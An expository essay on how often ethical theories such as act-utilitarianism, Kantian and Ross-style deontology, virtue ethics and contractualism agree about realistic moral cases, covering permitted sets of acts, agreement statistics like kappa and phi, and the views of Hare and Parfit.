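# How often ethical theories agree about realistic moral cases

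## Ethical theories and the claim that they mostly agree

Ethical theories are general accounts of what makes acts right or wrong. Most of the theories philosophers now discuss are forms of consequentialism, deontology, virtue ethics or contractualism. They differ on why lying is wrong or why people should pay their debts. But many philosophers think that in practice the theories recommend the same acts, except in a few hard dilemmas. This is a claim about frequency, which raises the question of how often the theories do agree.

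In *Moral Theory and its Role in Everyday Moral Thought and Action*, Brad Hooker (2018) describes a moral theory as an ultimate answer to the question "why?". A borrower can explain that she repaid a loan because she had promised to. If a child then asks why promises matter, and keeps asking why, the borrower will eventually either admit that she doesn't know or appeal to a moral theory.

### Four tests of right action

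Consequentialists hold that rightness depends only on how good the consequences are. In the simplest version, act-consequentialism, an act is right if it produces at least as much total value as any alternative. Utilitarians, the best-known consequentialists, count well-being as the value. SMU's *Kinds of Ethical Theories* distinguishes act-consequentialism, which is direct, from indirect forms, in which an act's rightness depends on the consequences of something other than the act, usually a rule. Hooker's theory, rule-consequentialism, is indirect. It holds that an act is wrong if it breaks the rules that would have the best expected results if a high percentage of people internalized them.

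Deontologists think that some duties or constraints hold even when breaking them would have better results. They differ over where the duties come from. Kantians judge an act by the principle on which the person acts, and *MoReBench* (2025), a test of moral reasoning in language models, defines Kantian deontology in roughly those terms. W. D. Ross and his successors start instead from several basic duties, including duties to do good, to avoid harming the innocent, to be honest and to be loyal to family and friends. They do not rank these duties strictly, so when two conflict, a person has to judge which is weightier.

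In virtue ethics, an act is right if a virtuous person would characteristically do it. A virtue is a stable disposition, such as honesty or compassion, that shapes what someone notices, feels and does. Roger Crisp (2020), in *Are We Climbing the Same Mountain?*, argues that this is really a version of deontology, since a virtuous person does a just act because it is just, not because people like her do such things. If Crisp is right, agreement between virtue ethicists and deontologists is agreement within one family of theories, so it is less impressive than it looks.

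Under T. M. Scanlon's version of contractualism, an act is wrong if any principles that no one could reasonably reject would rule it out. The test compares the strongest complaint that any single person could make against a principle with the strongest such complaint against the alternatives. Many small complaints do not add up to a large one, which is the main difference from utilitarianism. Philosophers often classify contractualism as a form of deontology too.

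Four ethical theories require the same act in an easy case, but for different reasons. A woman walking past a shallow pond sees a small child drowning. Nobody else is near, and wading in would only muddy her clothes. Act-consequentialism requires the rescue because saving the child's life is far better than any alternative. Ross-style pluralism requires it because she has a duty to do good and no conflicting duty. Virtue ethics requires it because a kind person would wade in, probably without deliberating, and only a callous person would walk on. Contractualism requires it because the child has a much stronger complaint against a principle that lets passers-by keep walking than the woman has against a duty of easy rescue. The child would lose a whole life, while the woman would only get muddy.

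The agreement does not extend very far beyond the pond case. Peter Singer, who introduced the case in 1972, used it to argue that people in rich countries must give far more to famine relief than they do. Under strict act consequentialism, a person must keep giving as long as the money does more good elsewhere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Theory* (2022) describes common-sense morality as letting people pursue their own important projects even when they could do more good by dropping them. Many deontologists and virtue ethicists want to keep that freedom.

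### Required, permitted, forbidden

A verdict is what a theory implies about a particular act. The theory permits the act if the agent may do it, requires it if she may do nothing else, and forbids it if she may not do it. Every required act is therefore also permitted.

Hooker gives the everyday example of an old woman with a walking cane who is about to step backwards into a pothole. A stranger beside her could warn her, lift her out of the way, do nothing, or push her in. The stranger never considers pushing her. Lifting her would frighten her and might injure the stranger's back, so the stranger calls out. Every theory described above favours the warning, but they might still differ about lifting her. An act-consequentialist forbids it because it does less good than a warning, while a pluralist could regard it as clumsy but permissible.

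This difference between theories that require the best act and theories that permit less affects many ordinary choices. Bernard Williams complained that moral theories leave no room for neutral decisions, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the complaint with the choice of shoes for work. If one pair would do slightly more good than the others, a strict act-consequentialist must say that the wearer is required to choose it. Most deontologists would let her wear what she likes. The two theories disagree about whether she may wear any of the other pairs, but she can satisfy both by wearing the best one.

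### Theories and the people who hold them

Supporters of a theory don't always do what it implies. A utilitarian can get the facts wrong, or lack the courage to do what she thinks right. She may also have good utilitarian reasons for not consulting the theory at all. Crisp distinguishes the criterion of rightness, which is what makes an act right, from the decision procedure, which is the method a person should use to choose. Hooker explains why act-consequentialists usually want the two to differ. People often lack the information to work out consequences, gathering it takes time that could be better used, and they miscalculate. They get better results by routinely keeping promises, telling the truth, standing by friends and family, and ignoring chances to steal.

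Suppose that breaking a minor promise would do slightly more good than keeping it. Act-consequentialism forbids keeping it, but a sensible act-consequentialist, following her routine, keeps it anyway, as does a deontologist. A survey of the two people would therefore record agreement, even though working out the verdicts from their theories would show disagreement.

### The claim and a doubt about it

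The claim that ethical theories mostly agree depends on separating two kinds of work in moral philosophy. Kagan (1992), in *The Structure of Normative Ethics*, calls one the study of normative factors, which covers the features of an act that matter morally and how they weigh against each other. The other is the study of foundations, where philosophers propose rival mechanisms that are supposed to generate those factors. Those who claim broad agreement hold that the disagreement is mostly about foundations. Two people can accept the same list of right acts and differ only over what makes them right.

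Hooker reviews act- and rule-consequentialism, contractualism, virtue ethics and Ross-style pluralism, and concludes that they differ in fundamental principle but "largely agree about how everyday moral thought should be conducted". By "everyday" he means routine and unexceptional for very many people. Utilitarians make a similar point to defend their theory. The *Introduction* to moral methodology in the online textbook utilitarianism.net recommends respecting commonsense rules and virtues in practice, and warns readers not to mistake utilitarian verdicts on stylised thought experiments for advice about real life. Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin approach agreement through cases rather than theories. In *The Abuse of Casuistry* they argue that moral understanding lies in recognising typical examples of cruelty, kindness or truth-telling, which even a small child can judge at a glance. A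 review of the book describes people for whom "the one thing they could not agree on was why they agreed".

Crisp doubts that ethical theories mostly agree in practice. He grants that egoists, consequentialists and deontologists could in principle agree, since each might find reasons to follow the same basic rules. But he expects such universal practical agreement to be "very rare", and thinks most holders of the three views will "frequently disagree with one another about what to do".

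Hooker and Crisp contradict each other less than they seem to. Hooker's claim is about how people should think, and theories can agree on that while giving different verdicts, as the minor promise shows. Crisp also includes egoism, the view that people should maximise their own good, which Hooker leaves out and which is the theory most likely to disagree with the others. Neither of them counts cases, so "largely" and "frequently" are well-informed impressions.

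We should expect ethical theories to agree on easy cases whether or not they agree on hard ones. Philosophers test theories against common-sense judgments, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, and few would have accepted a theory that told people to leave the child in the pond. The surviving theories all require the rescue partly because of how philosophers chose them, so their agreement here is weak evidence about cases that philosophers didn't use to choose them.

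Disagreement doesn't need an exotic setting either. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, imagine a diner, Kira, who must choose between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She divides her confidence among four moral views:

- 40% to a utilitarianism that counts only human welfare, which permits only the pork pie, the dish she would enjoy most;
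- 30% to one that also counts animals such as pigs but treats the welfare of clams as negligible, which permits only the linguine;
- 10% to one that counts all animals, which permits only the curry;
- 20% to a deontological ban on eating pork, which permits the linguine and the curry.

No dish is acceptable on all four views. Newberry and Ord designed the example to produce that result, so it is not evidence of how often dinner orders cause moral conflict. It does count against the idea that ethical theories differ in their foundations but agree in practice. Three of Kira's four views share a utilitarian foundation, yet each implies that she should order a different dish, because they differ on whose welfare counts.

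### Why the rate matters

If the theories nearly always agree, a doctor or a friend can give moral advice without first settling which theory is true. Someone unsure which to believe needs a method for handling that uncertainty only when the theories disagree. In those cases, the choice of method can change what she does. If Kira follows the view she finds most probable, she orders the pork pie. If she picks the dish most likely to be permissible, she orders the linguine, which has a 50% chance of being so. If she also weighs how much is at stake on each view, Newberry and Ord think she would probably end up with the curry. People who design AI systems face the problem on a larger scale. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a survey of research on giving AI systems human values, quotes the philosopher Iason Gabriel's judgment that no single moral theory is likely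 to capture the whole truth about morality. One cautious response, recommended in the World Economic Forum's *If Hollywood has taught us anything, it's that robots need ethics* (2016), is to let machines act autonomously only in areas where ethicists agree about acceptable behaviour. A stricter rule would have an AI do only what every credible theory permits, but sometimes no such act exists, because some theory may forbid even doing nothing. Designers then need a fallback, such as weighting the theories by how many people favour each, which *Accounting for Context* (2026) examines. How often they would need it depends on how often the theories conflict.

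### What a measurement has to settle

Measuring how often ethical theories agree requires four choices. The first is what counts as agreement: the same verdict on every act, the same act chosen, or merely some act that all the theories permit, as with the shoes. The second is which version of each theory to use, since the right dinner differs across at least three versions of utilitarianism. The third is which cases to include and which options each case offers. A sample of dinner orders may well give a different rate of agreement from a sample of runaway trolleys, and Kira's conflict would disappear if the menu included a dish that she would enjoy more than the pie and that harmed no animal. The fourth is the source of the verdicts, which could be a philosopher working from the theory's principles, people who say they hold the theory, paid annotators, or a language model told to judge as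 a Kantian would.

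## What counts as agreement, and how the rate is calculated

Counting agreements between theories first requires writing their verdicts in a common form. *What Matters and How it Matters* (Dietrich and List, 2017) treats a theory's verdicts as a function that takes a situation, with a list of acts open to the agent, and returns the acts on that list that the theory permits. These acts are the theory's permitted set. If the set contains a single act, the theory requires that act. If it is empty, every available act is wrong, which Dietrich and List call a moral dilemma.

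### Three measures of agreement

Write R₁ and R₂ for the permitted sets of two theories in the same case. The theories might agree in at least three ways:

- They give the same verdict on a particular act x, so that x is in both sets or in neither.
- They have identical permitted sets: R₁ = R₂.
- Their permitted sets overlap: R₁ ∩ R₂ ≠ ∅. At least one act is then jointly permissible. If the sets do not overlap, the case is a cross-theory conflict.

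These measures can give different results in an ordinary case. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) describes Alice, who has £20 to spend. She could buy a restaurant meal, or four bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. Even knowing all this, Alice might be unsure whether she is obliged to give the money away. We can add a third option, buying a stolen phone from a man in the street for £20.

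Act-utilitarianism, the form of act-consequentialism that counts well-being, permits only the nets, because they do far more good than the meal or the phone. A Ross-style pluralist may think that the duty to help strangers lets Alice spend some money on herself, and so permit both the meal and the nets. A virtue ethicist who sees nothing callous in an occasional dinner out also permits both. All three forbid the phone. If a is the meal, b the nets and c the phone, the permitted set is {b} for the act-utilitarian and {a, b} for each of the other two.

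Act-utilitarianism and pluralism give different verdicts on the meal and the same verdict on the phone. Both permit buying the nets, but act-utilitarianism also requires it. The two theories therefore agree on one act in three if the researcher separates required acts from merely permitted ones, and on two in three otherwise. If agreement means permitting exactly the same set of acts, they don't agree at all. But all three theories permit buying the nets, so Alice can satisfy them all by doing that, and there is no cross-theory conflict.

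Joint permissibility shows whether a person can avoid wrongdoing on every theory, but not whether the theories judge people alike. If Alice goes out to dinner, the utilitarian thinks she has acted wrongly and the pluralist doesn't, and philosophers have argued about that difference ever since Singer's pond example. Satisfying every theory is also demanding. Act-utilitarianism usually permits only one act, so the jointly permissible act is usually whatever act-utilitarianism requires, and Alice would have to give up the dinner every time.

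She would have no such way out in a cross-theory conflict. *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability* (Baum, Hermanns and Speith, 2019) describes a hypothetical hospital robot with enough charge to resuscitate a patient but not to return to its charging station afterwards. Other patients will probably need resuscitating later. With suitable numbers, recharging has the higher expected value, so a theory that maximises expected value permits only recharging. Baum and colleagues expect at least some ethicists to insist on saving the patient who needs help now, and a theory that requires this permits only resuscitation. The permitted sets, {recharge} and {resuscitate}, are disjoint, so one of the theories forbids whatever the robot does.

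Baum and colleagues similarly work out what a machine may do by intersecting the sets of acts permitted by the highest-ranked moral principles that apply. They point out that if the machine must never stop working, its designers need principles that always permit at least one act in common. They also mention a looser alternative, the union of the sets, which contains every act that at least one principle permits. The union would let the robot do either thing, but only by ignoring one theory's prohibition.

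Any count needs to treat empty permitted sets separately. If two theories both forbid every option, they agree completely, but the case is a conflict by the definition above because no act is jointly permissible. Theories with several absolute prohibitions may forbid every option, but consequentialist theories normally permit at least one, because some option is always at least as good as the rest.

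A verdict also applies to an act in a particular situation, and can change when the other options change. Dietrich and List borrow an example from the economist Amartya Sen, in which a host offers a guest three pieces of cake. A rule of politeness forbids taking the biggest piece, so the guest may take the medium or the small one. If the big piece has already gone, the medium piece is now the biggest, and the rule permits only the small one. A second rule ranks the medium and small pieces equally, and both above the big one. When all three pieces are available, both rules forbid the big piece and permit the other two. Once the big piece has gone, only the second rule permits the medium one.

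Philosophers call two theories extensionally equivalent if they permit the same options in every possible situation. Dietrich and List cite Derek Parfit, who argued that his preferred versions of consequentialism, Kantianism and contractualism come close to this. A single mismatch in a sample of cases would refute a claim of full equivalence, but no finite sample could establish one.

### What a forced choice hides

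Many datasets offer two acts and record which one each theory favours, rather than the set of acts it permits. *MoralReason* (An and Du, 2026) presents a dataset of 680 such scenarios, labelled for utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics, built to train a language model to follow a chosen theory. Its definition allows a theory to align with both acts or with neither. But An and Du produced the labels by telling Claude Sonnet 4 to reason from one theory at a time and then pick an act, and it almost always ended up with exactly one. The correlation between utilitarianism's labels for the two acts is −0.997, where −1 would mean that the theory always aligns with exactly one of them.

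A label like this could mean that the theory forbids the other act, that it permits both acts and ranks one higher, or that it forbids both and the labeller picked the less bad one. Suppose a dataset offers Alice only the meal and the nets. Act-utilitarianism gets the label "nets". Pluralism permits both, but the labeller has to choose one. If the labeller chooses the nets because giving is more generous, the dataset records agreement, even though the theories disagree about whether Alice may go out to dinner. If the labeller chooses the meal, the dataset records a disagreement that looks the same as the one in the robot case, where the theories permit no act in common.

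One of An and Du's examples has the same ambiguity. A police officer faces an armed man who is threatening to kill his victim and won't drop the weapon. All three labels are in favour of shooting him. A deontologist would produce that label whether they thought that the officer may shoot or that he must. Dietrich and List suggest keeping the difference by recording a second set alongside the permitted set, containing the acts that a saint or hero would choose. For Alice, a pluralist's permitted set would then contain the meal and the nets, and the second set would contain only the nets.

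Forced choices put an upper limit on the rate of conflict. If each label picks an act that its theory permits, then whenever the labels agree, all the theories permit that act, so the theories can conflict only where the labels differ. In An and Du's data, the three labels differ in 171 of the 680 scenarios, so if the labels are right, the theories conflict in at most 25% of the scenarios. The true rate could be anywhere from zero to that limit. To narrow it down, a researcher would have to check separately whether each theory permits each act.

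An and Du also measure overlap by degree, dividing the number of acts that both theories favour by the number that at least one favours. The result runs from 0 for disjoint sets to 1 for identical ones. In Alice's case, the utilitarian and pluralist sets of permitted acts have an overlap of 1/2. This measure can give a lower figure than a simple rate of agreement. If two theories each favour one act per case and choose the same act in 90% of cases, their overlap is 0.9/1.1, or about 82%. An and Du were looking for theories that favour different acts, so they wanted the overlap to be low, and their choice of theories was not neutral about agreement.

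### Raw agreement, kappa and phi

Another kind of dataset takes one act per case and gives each theory's verdict on it, "acceptable" or "unacceptable". The results for two theories then fit in a table with four cells. Here are 100 invented cases:

| | Theory 2: acceptable | Theory 2: unacceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory 1: acceptable | 91 | 4 | 95 |
| Theory 1: unacceptable | 4 | 1 | 5 |
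| Total | 95 | 5 | 100 |

Raw agreement is the share of cases in which the verdicts match, here (91 + 1)/100 = 92%. Cohen's kappa compares this with the agreement to expect if the verdicts were statistically independent. If p and q are the two theories' base rates, meaning the shares of acts that they call acceptable, then

chance agreement = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

κ = (raw agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

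Both theories in the table accept 95% of acts. If their verdicts were independent, both would accept an act in 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of cases and both would reject it in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%. Chance agreement is therefore 90.5%. Observed agreement is 92%, so kappa is (0.92 − 0.905)/(1 − 0.905), or about 0.16. Kappa would be 1 if the theories always agreed and 0 if their verdicts were independent.

The phi coefficient is the ordinary correlation between the two sets of verdicts, counting "acceptable" as 1 and "unacceptable" as 0. If s is the share of cases in which both theories accept the act, then

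φ = (s − pq) / √(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))

In the table, s is 0.91, so phi is 0.0075/0.0475, or about 0.16 again. Phi and kappa are always equal when the two base rates are equal.

A reader could conclude that the theories are nearly equivalent from the 92% alone, or almost unrelated from the 0.16 alone. In *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026) show a similar gap in a real dataset, in which two vets examined the left eyes of 60 dogs and decided whether each eye was healthy enough for breeding. The vets agreed on 53 eyes, or 88%, but kappa was only 0.18 because both vets passed nearly every eye. When Kowalska and colleagues altered the data so that the 53 agreements divided almost evenly between passes and fails, kappa rose to 0.77, even though the vets still disagreed about seven eyes. *Measuring agreement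 among several raters* describes the same paradox for kappa-like measures in general, including those for more than two raters.

De Vet, Mokkink and colleagues (2013) argue in *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ* that, in medicine, the right measure of agreement depends on the question. A doctor who wonders whether a colleague would make the same diagnosis needs an absolute measure, such as raw agreement. Kappa is a relative measure of how well raters can tell patients apart, given how much the patients vary.

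For ethical theories, raw agreement answers the practical question of how often a person who judges by one theory would reach the other theory's verdict. If two theories agree about 92% of the acts that a nurse considers, she has to choose between them only for the other 8%. It doesn't matter to her that most of the agreement is about acts to which nobody objects. Kappa is better for asking whether the theories object to the same things. Two theories that each forbid 5% of acts, for completely unrelated reasons, would still agree about 90.5% of the time. An agreement rate of 92% is therefore poor evidence that their principles have much in common. (The word "chance" is a little misleading here, since theories don't guess. Independence only means that the acts one theory forbids are no more common among those the other forbids than among the rest.)

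De Vet and colleagues prefer to report agreement separately for each verdict. For "unacceptable", they double the number of shared rejections and divide by the two theories' rejections added together. In the table this is 2/(5 + 5) = 20%, so if one of these theories forbids an act, there is a one-in-five chance that the other does too. The same calculation for "acceptable" gives 182/190, or 96%. These two figures are probably the most useful for ethics, because people mostly consult moral theories about acts that might be wrong.

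Kappa can also be low because one theory is stricter than the other. Suppose act-utilitarianism accepts 60% of the acts in a sample, and pluralism accepts 95%, including all of the acts that act-utilitarianism accepts. The theories agree on 65% of acts, the most their base rates allow, but kappa is only about 0.15 and phi about 0.28. Kowalska and colleagues recommend reporting the highest kappa that the base rates allow next to the observed kappa. Here the two would be equal, which would show that all of the disagreement comes from act-utilitarianism's stricter standard.

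### From base rates to agreement

Some papers publish base rates and correlations without saying how often the theories agree, but the agreement rate follows from p, q and φ. Two theories agree when both accept an act or both reject it. They both accept it in a share s of cases. To find the share in which both reject it, subtract p and q from 1. This removes the shared acceptances twice, so add s back once, which gives 1 − p − q + s. The two shares together come to 1 − p − q + 2s. Rearranging the definition of phi gives s = pq + φ√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q)), and therefore

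agreement = 1 − p − q + 2(pq + φ√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q)))

When p and q are both 0.95 and φ is 0.158, this gives 92% agreement, as in the table. An and Du's utilitarian and virtue-ethics labels favour the first act in 58.5% and 71.5% of scenarios, respectively, and have a φ of 0.658, which gives about 83% agreement.

When the two base rates are equal, the formula reduces to 1 − 2p(1 − p)(1 − φ). The agreement rate then depends on the base rate at least as much as on the correlation:

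| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 80% | Base rate 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ = 0 | 50% | 68% | 90.5% |
| φ = 0.5 | 75% | 84% | 95.3% |
| φ = 0.9 | 95% | 96.8% | 99.1% |

Two unrelated theories that each accept 95% of acts agree more often than two fairly similar theories that each accept 80%. Adding harmless acts to the sample can therefore raise the agreement rate between theories.

### More than two theories

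Suppose that three theories each give a two-way verdict on an act. Either all three agree, or two agree against one. In a two-to-one split, the odd one out disagrees with both of the others, so exactly two of the three pairs disagree. Adding up the disagreement rates of the three pairs therefore counts every split case twice. If d₁₂ is the share of cases in which theories 1 and 2 disagree, and so on, then

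share of cases without unanimity = (d₁₂ + d₁₃ + d₂₃) / 2

If each pair of the three theories agrees in 90% of cases, all three agree in 85%. Multiplying the three pairwise rates would give 73%, which is too low because the pairs aren't independent. If theory 1 agrees with theory 2 and theory 2 agrees with theory 3, then theory 1 must agree with theory 3.

The identity fails when verdicts are three-way, because all three pairs can disagree, as when one theory requires an act, a second merely permits it and a third forbids it. If each pair agrees in 90% of cases, all three theories then agree in between 85% and 90%. With four theories and two-way verdicts, if each of the six pairs agrees in 90% of cases, all four agree in between 80% and 85%. The rate is 80% if every split is three to one and 85% if every split is two to two.

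Joint permissibility also falls or stays the same as the list of theories grows. An act is jointly permissible when every theory on the list permits it, so adding a theory can remove acts but never add one. On Kira's menu, the ban on pork leaves two dishes, adding the version of utilitarianism that ignores clams leaves one, and adding the version that counts all animals leaves none. A rate of joint permissibility therefore means little without the list of theories. If Hooker and Crisp counted the same cases and used the same list, except that Hooker left out egoism, Hooker would find at least as much joint permissibility as Crisp, and probably more.

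Comparing theories two at a time can miss a conflict. If three theories permit {a, b}, {b, c} and {a, c}, every pair has an act in common, but no act is in all three sets. A researcher who checked only pairs would report no conflict, even though no one could satisfy all three theories. This can happen only with three or more options. With two options, and theories that always permit something, an empty intersection means that one theory permits only a and another permits only b, so the pairwise check finds the conflict.

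An overall agreement figure can also hide a difference between easy and hard cases. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) gave five language models 100 moral scenarios and measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa but works for any number of raters. The same calculation applies when the raters are ethical theories. Without extended reasoning, alpha was 0.78 over all the scenarios but 0.08, close to chance, on the 21 where the models were not unanimous.

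The second figure is less alarming than it looks, because the scenarios were chosen for their lack of unanimity, which guarantees a low score. Five models form ten pairs. If at least one model dissents, at most six of those pairs can agree, and alpha cannot rise much above 0.2. On Madur's 21 scenarios, an average of 5.4 pairs agreed, which is close to the maximum of six. A study of how much theories agree on hard cases should decide which cases are hard before looking at the verdicts.

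### When a study finds no conflicts

Suppose a researcher draws n cases at random and finds no cross-theory conflict in any of them. If the true rate of conflict is r, the probability of this result is (1 − r)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on r is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%. Taking logarithms of (1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05 gives n ln(1 − r) ≈ −3, so r is about 3/n when r is small. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons, who might otherwise think an operation safe because none of their patients had yet had a particular complication. They give it for samples of more than 30.

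A study that finds no conflicts in 100 random cases is compatible with a conflict rate of 3%, and one that finds none in 300 is compatible with 1%. Even at 1%, someone who makes ten moral choices a day would face a conflict every ten days on average. To show that conflicts arise in fewer than one case in a thousand, a researcher would need about 3,000 cases with no conflicts.

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) points out that the standard confidence interval shrinks towards zero width as the observed rate approaches 0 or 1. A study with no conflicts in 20 cases would therefore report a rate of 0% with a margin of error of zero. Clopper–Pearson intervals avoid this problem by using exact binomial probabilities. The 95% version allows 2.5% for error on each side, so its upper limit after zero conflicts is about 3.7/n, a little higher than the simple rule's. For 20 cases, the upper limit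 is 17%.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) argues that people should include their prior knowledge in the calculation. One reader might expect conflict in about one case in 50, and another, closer to Crisp, in about one in ten. Their expectations can be represented by beta distributions, a standard way of describing uncertainty about a rate, with parameters (1, 49) and (2, 18). After 100 cases without a conflict, both should expect fewer conflicts than before, but the first reader can be 95% sure that the rate is below 2.0%, and the second that it is below 3.9%.

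All of these bounds assume that the cases are independent and the labels correct. Twenty rewordings of one scenario contain little more information than the scenario itself. Kowalska and colleagues similarly warn against treating two eyes from the same dog as separate observations. If the labelling method detects only half of the real conflicts, the bound doubles to 6/n. The bound also applies only to the population the researcher sampled. A hundred scenarios written by a philosopher are not a random sample of the choices people face, so finding no conflict among them does not show that conflicts occur in at most 3% of those choices.

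## Which version of each theory gives the verdict

Deontology's verdict on lying depends on which version of the theory is used. Kant held that every lie is wrong, even one told to a murderer who asks where his intended victim is hiding. A threshold deontologist thinks constraints hold only until enough good is at stake, and so would lie to the murderer. Ross would weigh honesty against the duty to prevent harm, and presumably would lie too. A researcher who records a single verdict for "deontology" has picked one of these views, perhaps without noticing.

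The word "consequentialism" is just as unspecific. McElwee (2020) points out in *The Ambitions of Consequentialism* that it doesn't specify whether the theory assesses acts, rules, motives or character traits, which things make an outcome good, or which distribution of those things is best.

### Five cases and seven versions

Even a handful of ordinary cases is enough to show how much the choice of version matters. Each of these five asks about one act:

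- Lie: telling a host that a disappointing dinner was delicious, when he has asked directly and the truth would hurt him and help nobody.
- Promise: breaking a promise to help a friend move house, in order to do slightly more good elsewhere, even after allowing for the friend's disappointment.
- Meat: buying a factory-farmed chicken when a vegetarian dinner would be nearly as enjoyable.
- Silence: saying nothing about a friend who is stealing from the charity where they both work and has refused to stop.
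- Luxury: spending £20 on a restaurant meal, as Alice might, when the money could buy bed nets.

In the table, P means the theory permits the act, and F means the theory forbids it. A question mark means that people who accept the theory could reasonably dispute the verdict, in which case the letter gives the more likely answer. Each verdict is an inference from the theory's principles and the details above, not a survey result.

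| | Lie | Promise | Meat | Silence | Luxury |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | P | P | F? | F | F |
| Rule consequentialism | P? | F | F? | F | P |
| Satisficing consequentialism | P | P | P | P | P |
| Kant, with the strict ban on lying | F | F | P? | P? | P |
| Ross's prima facie duties | P? | F | F? | F? | P |
| Threshold deontology | F? | F | P? | P? | P |
| Hursthouse's virtuous-agent test | P? | F | F? | F? | P |

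Act utilitarianism judges each act by its consequences, so it permits the lie and the broken promise and forbids the other three acts. Its verdict on the chicken is open to dispute. Like the verdict on Kira's dinner, it depends on whether chickens' welfare counts, and it also depends on whether one customer's purchase changes how many birds a farm raises. Rule consequentialism forbids breaking the promise, because people could hardly rely on each other if everyone broke promises for slight gains. It would probably require Alice to give something to charity, but not every spare £20. The lie is harder to judge, because a rule allowing kind lies would spare people's feelings but might also make compliments worthless.

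Satisficing consequentialists think an act can be right if its results are good enough. The row uses a version that Brown (2011) invented as an example in *Consequentialize This*. On this version, an option is right if it leads to at least 0.8 times as much total well-being, counting everyone in the world, as every alternative. No choice in the table changes that total by a fifth, so the theory permits every option there. It would also permit the passer-by to leave the child in the pond. A version that compared only the good at stake in the choice would forbid Alice's meal, because a pleasant evening is worth much less than 80% of protecting eight children from malaria. Satisficing therefore gives no verdict until someone specifies both how much good is enough and which good to count.

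Kant's ban on lying decides only the first case. The rest of his row comes from his other views: a strict duty to keep promises, a duty to help others that leaves some choice about when and how, and the claim that we have duties regarding animals but none to them. Some modern Kantians, including Christine Korsgaard, reject that last claim. A Kantian might call silence complicity even though it is not a lie, at least when nobody has asked. Threshold deontology matches Kant in all five cases because too little good is at stake to reach the threshold, although a threshold deontologist could hold that no constraint forbids polite lies.

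Ross and the virtue ethicist Rosalind Hursthouse both rely on judgment, so three of the five cells in each of their rows have question marks. Two followers of Ross could disagree about whether loyalty to the friend outweighs the harm to the charity without either misreading him.

The next table shows in how many of the five cases each consequentialist theory agrees with each deontological one. The range in brackets gives the lowest and highest possible counts if the disputed verdicts can go either way.

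| | Kant | Threshold deontology | Ross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 0 (0–2) | 0 (0–3) | 3 (0–3) |
| Rule consequentialism | 2 (2–5) | 2 (2–5) | 5 (2–5) |
| Satisficing consequentialism | 3 (1–3) | 3 (1–4) | 2 (1–4) |

Whether consequentialism and deontology agree depends on which version represents each. On the likelier verdicts, act utilitarianism and Kant's theory agree in none of the cases, while rule consequentialism and Ross's theory agree in all of the same cases. These figures don't estimate agreement in everyday life, because the cases are ones that people argue about. Disputed verdicts also make the figures much less certain, and rule consequentialism and Ross's theory could agree in as few as two cases.

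Whether all seven theories permit the same act depends less on which version of each is used. On the likelier verdicts, all seven permit the vegetarian dinner, reporting the friend and buying the nets. The promise and the lie are cross-theory conflicts because act utilitarianism requires breaking the promise and telling the lie, while Kant forbids both. Without act utilitarianism, every remaining theory permits keeping the promise, but the lie would still be a conflict if Ross or Hursthouse thought that kindness required telling it.

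### Hare's two levels

Act utilitarianism has the lowest counts in the table, but R. M. Hare argued that a sensible utilitarian would behave much like other decent people. In *Moral Thinking* (1981), he distinguished between intuitive and critical moral thinking. At the intuitive level, people follow fairly simple principles they learned as children, such as keeping promises, and feel guilty when they break them. At the critical level, they choose those principles, and settle conflicts between them, by asking what would best satisfy the preferences of everyone affected. Hare imagined an archangel with unlimited knowledge and no bias, who could always think at the critical level. Human beings know less and favour themselves, so Hare held that critical thinking would lead them to rely on their intuitive principles most of the time.

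Suppose, using invented numbers, that a woman makes 100 promises and that breaking five of them would do more good than keeping them. If she keeps them all, she does the best thing 95 times. If she judges each promise separately, she might spot three of the five exceptions but also break ten promises that she should have kept. She would then do the best thing only 88 times. Hare's utilitarian therefore keeps all 100, as a strict deontologist would.

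The argument works only if the exceptions are either rare and minor or hard to recognise. If breaking one of the five promises would save a life, and she could easily see that, following the rule would do worse than using her own judgment. Hare would agree, since he thought that unusual cases call for critical thinking. He therefore predicts agreement only about routine choices. Even there, the theories disagree about five of the 100 acts, as with the minor promise earlier. Critical thinking also does not always support the principles people grew up with. For example, it could recommend teaching children not to eat factory-farmed meat.

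Bernard Williams objected that people can't keep the two levels apart. Someone who really values honesty doesn't think of it as a useful habit, and if she begins to, it may stop working as one. Utilitarians can reply that people often reflect on their habits at quiet moments without losing them. How well people manage this is partly a question for psychologists. If Williams is right, a utilitarian who tried to live by Hare's scheme would sometimes calculate when she should keep her word, and so would agree with deontologists less often than Hare expected.

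Hare also called himself a Kantian. In *On What Matters*, an essay in the London Review of Books, Allan Gibbard recalls Hare's claim that whatever is coherent and systematic in Kant turns out to be utilitarian. Gibbard adds that most of Kant's followers have regarded Hare's Kantianism as bogus.

### Parfit's mountain

Derek Parfit gave the best-known argument that rival theories coincide. In *On What Matters* (2011), he argued that the best versions of Kantianism, contractualism and rule consequentialism forbid the same acts. He wrote that their supporters are "climbing the same mountain on different sides". He called the combined view the Triple Theory.

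The argument starts from the principle that we ought to act on the principles whose universal acceptance everyone could rationally will. Parfit (2004) developed it from Kant's formulas in *What We Could Rationally Will*. Gibbard explains the next step with one of Parfit's examples, in which five girls are stranded on one rock and a sixth on another, and a rescuer can reach only one rock. The sixth girl could rationally will her own rescue. Parfit thinks she could also rationally will the rescue of the five, because it would be rational, though not rationally required, for her to give up her life for theirs. None of the five could rationally will that she and the other four die so that the sixth can live. Saving the five is therefore the only choice that all six could rationally will.

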